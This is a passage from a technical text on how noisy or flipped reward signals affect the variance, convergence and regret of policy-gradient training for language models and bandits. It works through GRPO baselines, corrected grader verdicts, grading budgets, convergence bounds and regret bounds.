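A clean variance of zero is peculiar to the toy problem. In language-model training, each prompt has its own gradient, and a batch contains only some of the prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, divide the variance accordingly. Let $V_w$ be the variance among responses to the same prompt, and $V_b$ the variance of the average gradient from one prompt to another. A batch of $K$ rollouts with $m$ responses per prompt has variance

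$$\frac{V_w + m V_b}{K}$$

They checked the formula on a seven-billion-parameter model with a fixed total number of rollouts. Eight responses per prompt always gave higher gradient variance than one, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues split the variance in the same way for GRPO and model the reuse of old rollouts as an increase in within-prompt variance.

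Independent reward noise adds $\sigma^2 F$ to $V_w$ and nothing to $V_b$. Suppose the two actions earn 1 and 0, as before, in half of the prompts, and earn the same reward as each other in the other half. The policy has one shared parameter, with $p = 0.5$, and each prompt has its ideal baseline. Without noise, every estimate is 0.25 for prompts in the first half and 0 for prompts in the second, so $V_w = 0$ and $V_b = 0.0156$.

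With one response per prompt, noise of $\sigma = 1$ raises the variance 17-fold, from 0.0156 to 0.2656 (before dividing by $K$). With eight responses per prompt, it raises the variance only threefold, from 0.125 to 0.375. The ratio is smaller with eight responses because the clean variance is higher, not because the design is more robust to noise. The noisy estimate is less precise with eight responses per prompt than with one.

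### Errors shared by a whole group

Suppose a marker is generous all morning and adds 0.7 to every mark. Four answers to one question that deserve 1, 1, 0 and 0 then get 1.7, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 1.2. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the same as without the bonus. This removes the shared error from every individual estimate, not just on average. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but the shared error doesn't affect that either, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves the spread unchanged.

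Without subtracting the group mean, a shared error $c$ would multiply the group's average score. That average has variance $F/m$, so the shared error would add $\sigma^2 F/m$ to the variance, exactly as much as independent errors of the same size. Subtracting the group mean removes this added variance.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates that subtracting the mean of $S$ samples leaves a fraction $1 - 1/S$ of the variance of independent reward errors, or 87.5 per cent for groups of eight. This reduction does not make the gradient estimate more precise, because each reward is part of the mean subtracted from it, which shrinks the expected gradient by the same factor. Restoring the gradient's size multiplies the noise variance by the square of $S/(S-1)$, which leaves it $S/(S-1)$ times as large as with a known baseline.

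Comparing each reward with the mean of the *other* rewards in the group gives the same result directly, without shrinking the expected gradient. This doubles the noise variance in groups of two and raises it by a seventh in groups of eight. Larger groups make the baseline more precise but, for a fixed number of rollouts, leave fewer prompts in the batch.

Choi and colleagues avoid this conflict by using a linear formula to predict the baseline from the language model's internal state. They take the state from a second response to the same prompt, which keeps the baseline independent of the response it is applied to. They fit the formula to many recent rewards, so independent errors in those rewards should partly average out.

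Most real errors will be partly shared within a group. If any two errors in a group have correlation $\rho$, the part that behaves like independent noise has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Subtracting the group mean cancels a shared error only if the error is additive. If a grader confuses "pass" and "fail" for a whole group, advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become −0.5 and +0.5, and subtracting the mean does not correct the signs.

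### Corrected verdicts after random flips

The corrected reward, (observed reward − false-positive rate)/$J$, restores the size of the expected gradient after random flips but increases the variance. A verdict on a right answer has variance $\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})$, and a verdict on a wrong answer has variance $\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})$. Subtracting the false-positive rate leaves both variances unchanged, but dividing by $J$ multiplies them by $1/J^2$.

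When 20 per cent of verdicts flip in each direction, $J$ is 0.6 and the noise variance rises from 0.16 to 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. In the two-action example without a baseline, the total variance is 0.0625 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.174. That is 2.8 times the clean variance, so the correction needs 2.8 times as many rollouts as a perfect grader would. The cost rises steeply as the verdicts approach coin tosses:

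| Flips in each direction | $J$ | Noise variance after correction | Rollouts relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.31 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6.00 | 25 |

In this example the last column is exactly $1/J^2$. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* proves an upper limit on the number of samples that grows by the same factor for pass/fail rewards. That limit is for a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

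The same calculation works for unequal error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of two reward models for mathematics and one for code. If the errors were random flips at those rates, training with corrected rewards would need 2.5 and 4.7 times as many rollouts for the two mathematics models, and 16 times as many for the code model, which had a $J$ of 0.24.

Dividing by $J$ scales the signal and the noise equally, so it does not itself make an estimate less precise relative to the gradient. With 20 per cent flips, the uncorrected estimate has mean 0.15 and variance 0.1025. Dividing it by 0.6 restores the mean to 0.25 and raises the variance to 0.285, which is 4.6 times the clean value. The full correction needs only 2.8 times as many rollouts as clean rewards do, because it also subtracts the false-positive rate, which acts as a baseline here. If a good baseline is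 already in use, the correction fixes the step size but does not improve precision.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the rescaling has no effect in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor in the rewards. They therefore divide by an estimate of the *true* rewards' standard deviation, which they obtain by subtracting the variance due to flips. With 20 per cent flips and half of the answers right, the corrected rewards have variance 0.694. Subtracting the 0.444 due to flips leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards.

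### Making up for flips with more rollouts

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra rollouts can replace an accurate grader. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K school arithmetic problems, randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts during training, and then measured accuracy with the exact grader. More rollouts per prompt improved accuracy at every noise level, with diminishing returns, but did not close the gap to the noise-free runs. They conclude that extra computation cannot replace a good grader.

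That gap is between runs with the same number of rollouts. The effective-sample-size formula predicts that it persists as both runs get more rollouts, because the clean estimate becomes more precise too. Comparing many noisy rollouts with few clean ones is a fairer test of whether extra rollouts can make up for noise. In additional runs with equal flip rates in both directions, the larger model reached a higher accuracy with 64 rollouts per prompt and 30 per cent flips than with 4 rollouts and a perfect grader. The smaller model did so even with 40 per cent flips. Sixteen times as many rollouts were therefore enough to make up for the noise, at least when the clean run used very small groups.

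These runs do not establish how many extra rollouts would offset a given rate of grading errors. Each setting had a single run, and training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can by itself leave a lasting gap. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results, in which each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points to the larger model's final accuracy. The same formula predicts that a grader with 20 per cent flips in both directions would beat a perfect one by 7 points, so there is little reason to trust its estimates of the effect of noise.

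### Better grades or more rollouts

Someone with a fixed budget can often choose between a few careful grades and many careless ones. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice as follows. Grading one rollout costs $c$ and leaves noise variance $\sigma^2(c)$. A grading budget $B$ then pays for $K = B/c$ rollouts, and their bound on the added variance is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2(c)}{K} = \frac{c\,\sigma^2(c)}{B}$$

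The best grade is the one that minimises $c\,\sigma^2(c)$, and the answer depends on how fast money reduces noise. They work out three cases:

- **Power law**, $\sigma^2 = A c^{-q}$. If $q > 1$, noise falls faster than cost rises, and the most expensive grades are best. If $q < 1$, the cheapest are best. At $q = 1$ the choice makes no difference.
- **Exact grading at a finite price**, $\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2(1 - c/c_{\max})$. Both extremes bring the product to zero, and grades at half the maximum price are the worst choice.
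- **Noise that money cannot remove**, $\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2 + A/c$. The cheapest grades are best.

Averaging $n$ independent grades takes $n$ times as much grading and divides the noise variance by $n$, which is the case $q = 1$. Noise therefore adds the same variance to 300 rollouts with one grade each as to 100 rollouts with three grades each, but the clean variance is lower with 300 rollouts. In the two-action example with $\sigma = 1$ for a single grade, the total variance is 0.00104 with 300 rollouts and 0.00146 with 100.

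The analysis also treats the rollouts themselves as free, which is why it can recommend grades of almost no cost in almost unlimited numbers. Suppose instead that generating a rollout costs $g$. The budget then pays for $B/(g+c)$ rollouts, and with noise variance $A/c$ the total variance is

$$\frac{(g + c)\,(V_0 + AF/c)}{B} = \frac{g V_0 + AF + c V_0 + g AF/c}{B}$$

Only the last two terms in the numerator depend on $c$. One rises with $c$ and the other falls, and their sum is smallest at

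$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{g A F}{V_0}}$$

In the example, let a rollout cost 1 and a grade cost 1, with $\sigma = 1$ for a single grade, so $A = 1$. Then $c^* = \sqrt{0.25/0.0625} = 2$, or two grades per rollout. A budget of 300 gives:

| Grades per rollout | Rollouts | Variance of one estimate | Variance of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.3125 | 0.00208 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1875 | 0.00188 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.1458 | 0.00194 |
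| 4 | 60 | 0.1250 | 0.00208 |

Using one grade or four per rollout would raise the variance by only about 11 per cent above the minimum. At the optimum, the ratio of the grading budget to the generation budget equals the ratio of noise variance to clean variance, which is two to one here. If a rollout used as much of the budget as 100 grades, the best number would be 20 grades per rollout.

With a better baseline, more of the budget should go to grading, because the baseline lowers $V_0$ without changing the noise. In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt and ideal baselines, $V_0$ is 0.0156 with one response per prompt, and the best number of grades rises from two to four. If $V_0$ were zero, the best choice under the formula would be to use the whole budget to grade a single rollout.

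Generation costs also change the other two cases. Noise that money cannot remove acts like extra clean variance, so $V_0 + \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2 F$ replaces $V_0$ in the formula for $c^*$. In the two-action example, a floor of 0.5 lowers the best spending on grades from 2 to about 1.15 per rollout. When exact grading is available at a finite price, the best choice is still one of the two extremes. Exact grading is better if $c_{\max}/g$ is below $\sigma_0^2 F/V_0$. In the example with $\sigma_0 = 1$, this holds when an exact grade costs less than generating four rollouts.

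All of these calculations assume that extra measurements add new information about the reward. A second reading by a human marker may do so, but rerunning a deterministic checking program does not.

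## Convergence theorems and the slowdown from added variance

The theory of stochastic gradient ascent relates the variance of one update, $V = (V_0 + \sigma^2 F)/K$, to the number of training steps needed. Its standard theorems assume a smooth objective and an unbiased gradient estimate with bounded variance, so they apply unchanged to zero-mean reward noise.

### Progress in one step

A function is $L$-smooth if moving the parameters by some distance changes its gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. This limits how far the function can bend away from its tangent, so after an update $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\hat g$,

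$$U(\theta') \ge U(\theta) + \alpha\, \nabla U \cdot \hat g - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\|\hat g\|^2$$

Now average over the batches that could have been drawn at $\theta$. The estimate is unbiased, so the middle term becomes $\alpha\|\nabla U\|^2$. The average of $\|\hat g\|^2$ is $\|\nabla U\|^2 + V$. If $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\theta')] - U(\theta) \ge \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\nabla U\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,V$$

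The first term is the progress, which is proportional to $\alpha$, and the second is the loss due to variance, which is proportional to $\alpha^2$. A small enough step therefore improves the policy on average, however noisy the rewards are. In the two-action example at $p = 0.5$ with noise of +1 or −1, $\|\nabla U\|^2 = 0.0625$, $V = 0.3125$ and $L = 0.096$, so any $\alpha$ below about 2 guarantees an average improvement. The inequality is conservative, since the earlier example with $\alpha = 4$ still raised the average return from 0.5 to 0.62.

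Over $T$ steps the total improvement cannot exceed $D$, the difference between the highest possible return and the starting one. Adding up the inequality for all steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla U(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2D}{\alpha T} + L\alpha V$$

where $V$ is now an upper limit on the variance at every $\theta$ the run might visit. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a slightly more general version. The bound concerns the average over the run, so they output the parameters from a randomly chosen step, whose expected squared gradient equals that average. The last step has no such guarantee.

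### The best learning rate

A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the first term of the bound and enlarges the second. The two are equal, and their sum smallest, at

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{2D}{LVT}}, \qquad \text{where the bound is} \qquad 2\sqrt{\frac{2DLV}{T}}$$

The average squared gradient therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Reducing it to $\varepsilon^2$ takes $T = 8DLV/\varepsilon^4$ steps. A learning rate twice or half the optimal value raises the bound by only a quarter.

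These formulas apply when $\alpha^*$ is below $1/L$. If the variance is small enough that $\alpha^*$ would exceed $1/L$, the best choice is $\alpha = 1/L$, and the number of steps is of order $DL/\varepsilon^2$, as with exact gradients. Variance starts to increase the number of steps noticeably when $V$ is comparable to $\varepsilon^2$, the target for the squared gradient norm.

Even beyond that point, reward noise may be a small part of the variance. The number of steps is proportional to $V_0 + \sigma^2 F$. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the number of steps if the noise term dominates, but has little effect if $\sigma^2 F$ is well below $V_0$. The table below applies the bound to the two-action example, starting at $p = 0.5$ with one rollout per step and no baseline. The target is a root-mean-square gradient of 0.1, the gradient's value at $p = 0.89$.

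| $\sigma$ | Largest variance at any $p$ | Best $\alpha$ | Sufficient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.49 | 406 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.48 | 413 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.33 | 598 |
| 1 | 0.326 | 0.16 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.049 | 4,100 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 0.013 | 15,600 |

Noise of 0.1 increases the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, while raising it from 2 to 4 multiplies the number by 3.8. The gradient is also 0.1 at $p = 0.11$, where the policy is bad, so these are the steps needed to reach a flat region, not necessarily a good policy.

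### A matching lower bound

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, for any algorithm that receives unbiased gradient estimates with variance at most $V$, there are smooth objectives on which it needs at least a constant times $DLV/\varepsilon^4$ estimates. Plain stochastic gradient ascent is therefore optimal for this class of problems, up to a constant factor.

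The proof builds an objective with about $DL/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates that the algorithm must discover one after another, because even an exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate. The noise affects only that next coordinate. Most estimates are zero there, and a fraction of about $\varepsilon^2/V$ are large, which keeps the average correct. Each discovery then takes about $V/\varepsilon^2$ estimates, and multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the bound. Knowing the exact value of the objective at every query does not help. For concave objectives, the number of estimates needed for the search and the number needed to average out the noise add instead of multiplying.

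This is a worst case, with very many parameters and noise placed where it slows convergence most, so a particular policy-gradient problem may be much easier. Extra structure can also change the dependence on $\sigma$. Some algorithms evaluate the same random draw at two parameter settings and use the difference. If nearby settings give similar estimates, the leading term in the number of estimates is proportional to $\sqrt{V}/\varepsilon^3$, so when $\sigma$ dominates $V$, doubling $\sigma$ only doubles that term. Arjevani and colleagues proved that this rate is optimal too.

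The problem becomes harder if no single $V$ bounds the variance everywhere. In *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance*, Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let the variance grow with the squared distance from the starting point. In their worst case, the algorithm must travel a distance of order $D/\varepsilon$ before it reaches the difficult part of the objective, where the noise is large. The number of estimates needed then grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$.

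### Smaller steps and larger batches

With a constant learning rate, the first term of the upper bound goes to zero as training continues, but the second, $L\alpha V$, remains. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum. If the variance does not shrink too, the loss it causes at each step eventually cancels the progress from the gradient, and the parameters fluctuate around the optimum at a distance that depends on $\alpha$.

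Lower learning rates reduce this floor but slow progress. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) analyse the common remedy of training at a constant rate until progress stalls, then halving the rate and continuing. For strongly convex problems (which have a single, well-curved optimum), each halving of the rate halves the floor and doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. The remaining error then falls in inverse proportion to the total number of steps.

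Making the batch $K$ times as large divides the variance $V$ by $K$, which lowers the floor by the same factor without slowing the progress per step. Dividing the step size $\alpha$ by $K$ lowers the floor equally but takes $K$ times as many steps. Each of these steps uses $1/K$ as many rollouts as a large-batch step, so the total number of rollouts is the same. The large batch has the advantage that many machines can generate it at once.

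For less smooth policies, increasing the batch size $K$ lowers the floor more than reducing the step size $\alpha$ by the same factor. Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg (2022), in *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings*, let the gradient change in proportion to a power $\beta$ of the distance moved, with $\beta$ below 1. In their bound, the floor is of order $\alpha^{\beta}(\sigma_g/\sqrt{K})^{1+\beta}$, where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of a single-rollout gradient estimate. With $\beta = 0.5$, a fourfold reduction in $\alpha$ halves the floor, while a fourfold larger batch divides it by 2.8.

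Larger batches stop saving steps once the learning rate has reached its upper limit. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives a formula for the noise scale, the batch size at which each step makes half the maximum progress. For a single parameter, the noise scale is the single-rollout variance divided by the squared gradient. At $p = 0.5$ in the two-action example, the noise scale is 1 with exact rewards and 5 with noise of +1 or −1, so noisier rewards make larger batches worthwhile.

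Experiments on language models show a similar limit. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), GRPO runs with different batch sizes learned about equally fast per response, except at the large batch sizes of 2,048 and 4,096. *Two Clocks* (2026) adds that the critical batch size falls as the learning rate grows, so the noise scale alone does not determine it.

### Noise that fades as the policy settles

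The bound with a single $V$ treats the noise as equally strong throughout training. For a softmax policy, in which each action has its own logit, this is too pessimistic. Mei and colleagues proved that the average squared length of the estimate is at most a constant times the length of the true gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{8 R^3 n^{3/2}}{\Delta^2}\,\|\nabla U\|$$

Here $n$ is the number of arms, $R$ is the largest absolute reward that can be observed, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between the average rewards of two arms. The variance approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The curvature of $U$ does too, because it is at most three times the length of the gradient.

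The two-action example shows why these two facts help. The gradient is $g = p(1-p)$. The mean squared estimate is $p(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2 p(1-p)$, which is at most $(1+\sigma^2)\,g$, and the curvature is at most $g$. The loss from variance in one step is half of $\alpha^2$ times the curvature times the mean squared estimate. To leading order, this loss is at most $\alpha^2(1+\sigma^2)\,g^2/2$, compared with progress of $\alpha g^2$. Both shrink as $g^2$, so if $\alpha$ is below about $2/(1+\sigma^2)$, progress outweighs the loss at every stage of training, and the learning rate does not have to be lowered to avoid a floor.

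Near $p = 1$ the progress per step is about $\alpha(1-p)^2$, so the shortfall $1-p$ falls as $1/(\alpha t)$ after $t$ steps. Mei and colleagues proved a $1/t$ rate for any number of arms with distinct average rewards and a suitable constant learning rate. Reward noise worsens the constant but leaves the exponent of $t$ unchanged. In the two-action calculation the largest permitted $\alpha$ falls as $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, so doubling a large $\sigma$ still quadruples the time.

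The learning rate in the theorem is $\Delta^2/(40\,n^{3/2}R^3)$, far lower than this calculation suggests. For two arms worth 1 and 0, it is 0.0088 with exact rewards and 0.0011 with noise of +1 or −1, which raises $R$ from 1 to 2. The theorem requires bounded rewards, which excludes Gaussian noise, but Mei and colleagues used Gaussian noise with variance 1 in their simulations, with ten arms and a learning rate of 0.01. Averaged over ten runs of two million steps, the shortfall fell at close to the predicted $1/t$ rate.

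Convergence at a $1/t$ rate can also take a long time, because the constant depends on the best arm's lowest probability during training, which an unlucky series of early rewards can make very small. When the simulations started with the best arm at a probability of 0.02 or 0.03, the policy stayed on a plateau for a long time before it improved.

### A signal that fades faster

Although the variance shrinks, individual updates become less reliable as the policy improves. With two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$, the noise contributes a variance of $\sigma^2 p(1-p)$ to a single-rollout estimate, and the squared gradient is $\Delta^2p^2(1-p)^2$. Their ratio is

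$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2\, p(1-p)}$$

For $\sigma = \Delta = 1$, it rises from 4 at $p = 0.5$ to 101 at $p = 0.99$. Keeping the estimate's relative precision constant would therefore take about 25 times as many rollouts per update at the later stage.

At $p = 0.99$ the average update raises $\theta$ by only $0.0099\alpha$. With noise of +1 or −1, one update in 200 combines the bad action with an error of +1 and lowers $\theta$ by $0.99\alpha$, undoing 100 average steps. This does little harm because the policy is so close to deterministic. With $\alpha = 1$, $p$ falls only from 0.99 to 0.973. The two results are compatible because the harm done by variance depends on the curvature as well as the variance. Near the optimum both are proportional to $1-p$, so the harm is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, as is the squared gradient, even though the ratio of the variance to the squared gradient grows.

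A policy over continuous actions lacks this protection. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) studied control problems in which the policy draws its action from a normal distribution around a computed mean. The score for the mean is the action's deviation from it divided by the squared standard deviation $s^2$, so the score's mean squared length is $1/s^2$. As the policy narrows towards a single action, the variance added by independent reward noise therefore quadruples each time $s$ halves. Almost every action drawn from a narrow normal distribution has a long score, whereas a nearly deterministic softmax policy mostly picks an action with a very short one.

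Han and Yang studied problems with exact rewards, where the variance came from the sampled actions and from random starting states, which affect the return in ways the action does not control. For one-step linear systems with a broad range of starting states, they proved that the ratio of variance to squared gradient grows as $1/s^2$. They point out that a sufficiently accurate baseline can cancel the part of the return that depends only on the starting state.

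In their simulations, this ratio typically rose as the policy approached the optimum. On a simple model of a moving mass, exact gradient ascent converged smoothly, while training on sampled gradients began to oscillate. On a second system, with small batches and a high learning rate, one bad update near the optimum narrowed the policy, which raised the variance further until the policy collapsed. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and exact gradients prevented it. Han and Yang suggest rewarding the policy for staying random, which keeps $s$ above zero at the optimum, but a bad update can still push $s$ far below its value at the optimum.

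### Why the average final policy can change

The curvature of the return determines whether variance raises or lowers the average return after a step. Expanding the two-action probability around the average new parameter gives, for small steps,

$$\mathbb{E}[p(\theta + \alpha\hat g)] \approx p(\theta + \alpha g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 V\, p''(\theta)$$

The second derivative $p''$ is negative above $p = 0.5$ and positive below it. Added variance therefore lowers the average return of a policy that is already good. It slightly raises the average return of a bad policy, because an upward jump in $\theta$ raises the return more than an equal downward jump lowers it.

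From the second update onwards, noise changes even the average of $\theta$. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 4$, the average after one update is 1 with or without noise, but noise spreads the possible values more widely, and the gradient is smaller far from zero. The average gradient at the next step is 0.178 with exact rewards and 0.119 with noise, so the average $\theta$ after two updates is 1.71 with exact rewards and 1.48 with noise. Smaller learning rates reduce the difference.

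Whether noise changes the eventual policy depends on the algorithm. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the softmax policy gradient on a bandit with bounded rewards and distinct average rewards converges to the best arm with probability one at any constant learning rate. Noise then changes only the path and the time taken. The proof shows that the algorithm never ends up sampling a single arm forever, because its updates shrink as one arm comes to dominate. The natural policy gradient also reaches the best arm when it uses exact gradients, but with sampled actions it can settle on a worse one, as in the example from Chung and colleagues.

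### Noise with infinite variance

Some distributions have a mean but no finite variance, because extreme values are too common. Suppose the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-q}$, with $q$ between 1 and 2. If the error has mean zero for every action, the expected gradient is still correct, but averaging reduces the noise more slowly. The typical error of a mean of $K$ draws shrinks as $K^{-(1-1/q)}$, compared with $K^{-1/2}$ when the variance is finite. Halving the typical error takes four times as many rollouts with finite variance, eight times as many with $q = 1.5$, and 64 times as many with $q = 1.2$.

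The bound $2D/(\alpha T) + L\alpha V$ is then infinite, so it gives no guarantee. A single large error can also stall plain gradient ascent in practice. In the two-action example at $p = 0.5$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of +10,000 on the bad action moves $\theta$ by −500, after which the policy practically never tries the good action again.

Algorithms that rescale their gradients can still converge. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, proved this for Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of its size. If the $q$th moment of the gradient noise is bounded, for some $q$ above 1 and at most 2, Adam reaches an expected gradient length of $\varepsilon$ on smooth objectives with a number of gradient estimates of order

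$$\varepsilon^{-2-q/(q-1)}$$

This is the familiar $1/\varepsilon^4$ at $q = 2$, $1/\varepsilon^5$ at $q = 1.5$, and $1/\varepsilon^8$ at $q = 1.2$. Tyurin and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and the exponent is the best possible. Noise this extreme requires unbounded rewards, so a grader that scores on a fixed scale cannot produce it.

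## Regret bounds in bandit problems and their dependence on the noise level

Some lower bounds on regret in bandit theory hold for every algorithm, so we can use them to separate the delay that any algorithm would have from the delay that policy gradient adds. Convergence theorems bound how slowly policy gradient can learn, but they do not separate these two delays.

### What every algorithm must pay

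Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by $\Delta$, and each observed reward carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $m$ plays of each arm, the difference between their sample averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. Reducing this to $\Delta/2$ takes $8\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ plays of each arm. For $\Delta = 0.1$, that is 800 plays if $\sigma = 1$ and 3,200 if $\sigma = 2$. Even then, the worse arm has the higher sample average about 2 per cent of the time.

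In a long run, a 2 per cent chance of error is too high. An algorithm that wrongly drops the better arm loses $\Delta$ in every remaining round, so over $n$ rounds the chance of this mistake must fall to about $1/n$. With Gaussian noise, the chance that an arm as good as the best one would look as poor as the worse arm does after $m$ plays is roughly $e^{-m\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. This reaches $1/n$ at $m = 2\sigma^2\log(n)/\Delta^2$. Each of these plays costs $\Delta$, so the regret for each suboptimal arm is about

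$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \log n}{\Delta}$$

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this is the best possible rate as $n$ grows, for Gaussian arms of known variance and any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $n$ whatever the gaps are. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 276 for $\sigma = 1$ and 1,105 for $\sigma = 2$, compared with 50,000 for choosing arms at random. The algorithm then plays the worse arm in about 0.3 per cent of the rounds for $\sigma = 1$ and 1.1 per cent for $\sigma = 2$.

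A smaller gap can make the regret much larger, but only up to a point. Nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart, but confusing them adds little regret, because the total can never exceed $\Delta n$. Ignoring logarithms, the regret from telling them apart is $\sigma^2/\Delta$. The two expressions are equal at $\Delta = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where both are $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is the order of the worst-case regret over all gaps. For a million rounds, this is about 1,000 with $\sigma = 1$ (at a gap of 0.001) and about 2,000 with $\sigma = 2$ (at a gap of 0.002).

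For a given gap $\Delta$, regret scales as $\sigma^2/\Delta$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ quadruples the regret. The worst-case regret only doubles, because the hardest gap is proportional to $\sigma$ and cancels one factor of $\sigma$.

*One Good Source is All You Need* (Anand, Luo and Saha, 2026) gives both scalings for a learner that chooses an arm and also one of several feedback sources with different, unknown noise levels. Let $\sigma_*$ be the standard deviation of the least noisy source. Up to logarithmic factors and some regret from set-up, the algorithm's regret is the sum of $\sigma_*^2\log(n)/\Delta_i$ over the suboptimal arms, or $\sigma_*\sqrt{dn}$ in the worst case with $d$ arms. Finding the best source adds regret that does not grow with $n$, apart from logarithms. The result requires every source to have zero-mean noise, so it would not help a learner choose between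 a noisy grader and a biased one.

### Noise that varies from round to round

A grader may be more reliable on some questions than on others. He and Gu (2025), in *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits*, let the noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ differ from round to round. In their setting, the learner sees a new set of actions in each round. Each action comes with a list of $f$ numbers, its features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For any sequence of variances fixed in advance, with a total of at least order $f^2$, they construct a problem on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order

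$$\frac{f}{\log n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sigma_t^2}$$

If the variance is constant, this is $f\sigma\sqrt{n}$ up to the logarithm, the same dependence on $\sigma$ as in the worst-case bound above. The bound depends on the sum of the variances, so a few noisy rounds can raise it substantially. If $\sigma_t$ is 1 in one round out of a hundred and 0.1 in the others, the noisy rounds contribute about half of the total variance, and the bound is about 40 per cent higher than if $\sigma_t$ were 0.1 in every round.

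SAVE, an algorithm that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, matches He and Gu's lower bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing the variances. That bound holds even for a learner that is given all the variances at the start, so in the worst case, knowing the noise levels in advance reduces regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

The proof assigns separate unknown weights to rounds with different noise levels, so the learner cannot use accurate observations from quiet rounds to learn about the actions available in noisy ones. Without this separation the bound can fail. For example, if the same actions are available in every round and the first $f$ rounds have no noise, the learner can try $f$ suitable actions once each, work out all the weights and make no further mistakes, however noisy the later rounds are.

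### The learning-rate limit for two arms

Many bandit algorithms keep an average and a count for each arm, from which they can compute how uncertain each average is. Softmax policy gradient keeps only the logits, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far a single noisy reward moves them. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, analysed the effect of $\alpha$ on regret by splitting the regret into two parts. If $p$ is the probability of the better of two arms, the expected loss in one round is

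$$\Delta(1-p) = \Delta\,p(1-p) + \Delta\,(1-p)^2$$

The second part is large only when $p$ is far from 1, and Baudry and colleagues call its total the failure regret.

A continuous-time approximation makes the role of the noise explicit. It replaces the many small updates with a continuous random process that has the same average and variance. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, and Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, both use this approach. Let $Z$ be the better arm's logit minus the other arm's. Per unit of time, $Z$ rises by $2\alpha\Delta\,p(1-p)$ on average, with variance $4\alpha^2\sigma^2p(1-p)$. (The factor of 2 arises because each update raises one logit and lowers the other equally.)

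The odds against the better arm are $x = (1-p)/p = e^{-Z}$. A rise in $Z$ lowers $x$, but random fluctuations in $Z$ raise the average of $x$, because the exponential curves upwards. The size of this second effect is half the variance times $x$. Together, the two effects change $x$ at an average rate of

$$x\left[-2\alpha\Delta\,p(1-p) + 2\alpha^2\sigma^2p(1-p)\right] = -2\alpha(1-p)^2(\Delta - \alpha\sigma^2)$$

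The odds against the better arm therefore fall on average only if

$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}$$

Doubling $\sigma$ reduces this limit to a quarter.

Below the limit, the rate also bounds the regret. If the two arms start out equally likely, $x$ starts at 1. It can never become negative, so the expected total of $(1-p)^2$ is at most $1/(2\alpha(\Delta-\alpha\sigma^2))$. The other part of the regret equals the average final value of $Z$ divided by $2\alpha$. A similar calculation shows that the average of $e^Z$ grows at most linearly, so $Z$ grows at most logarithmically. The result is

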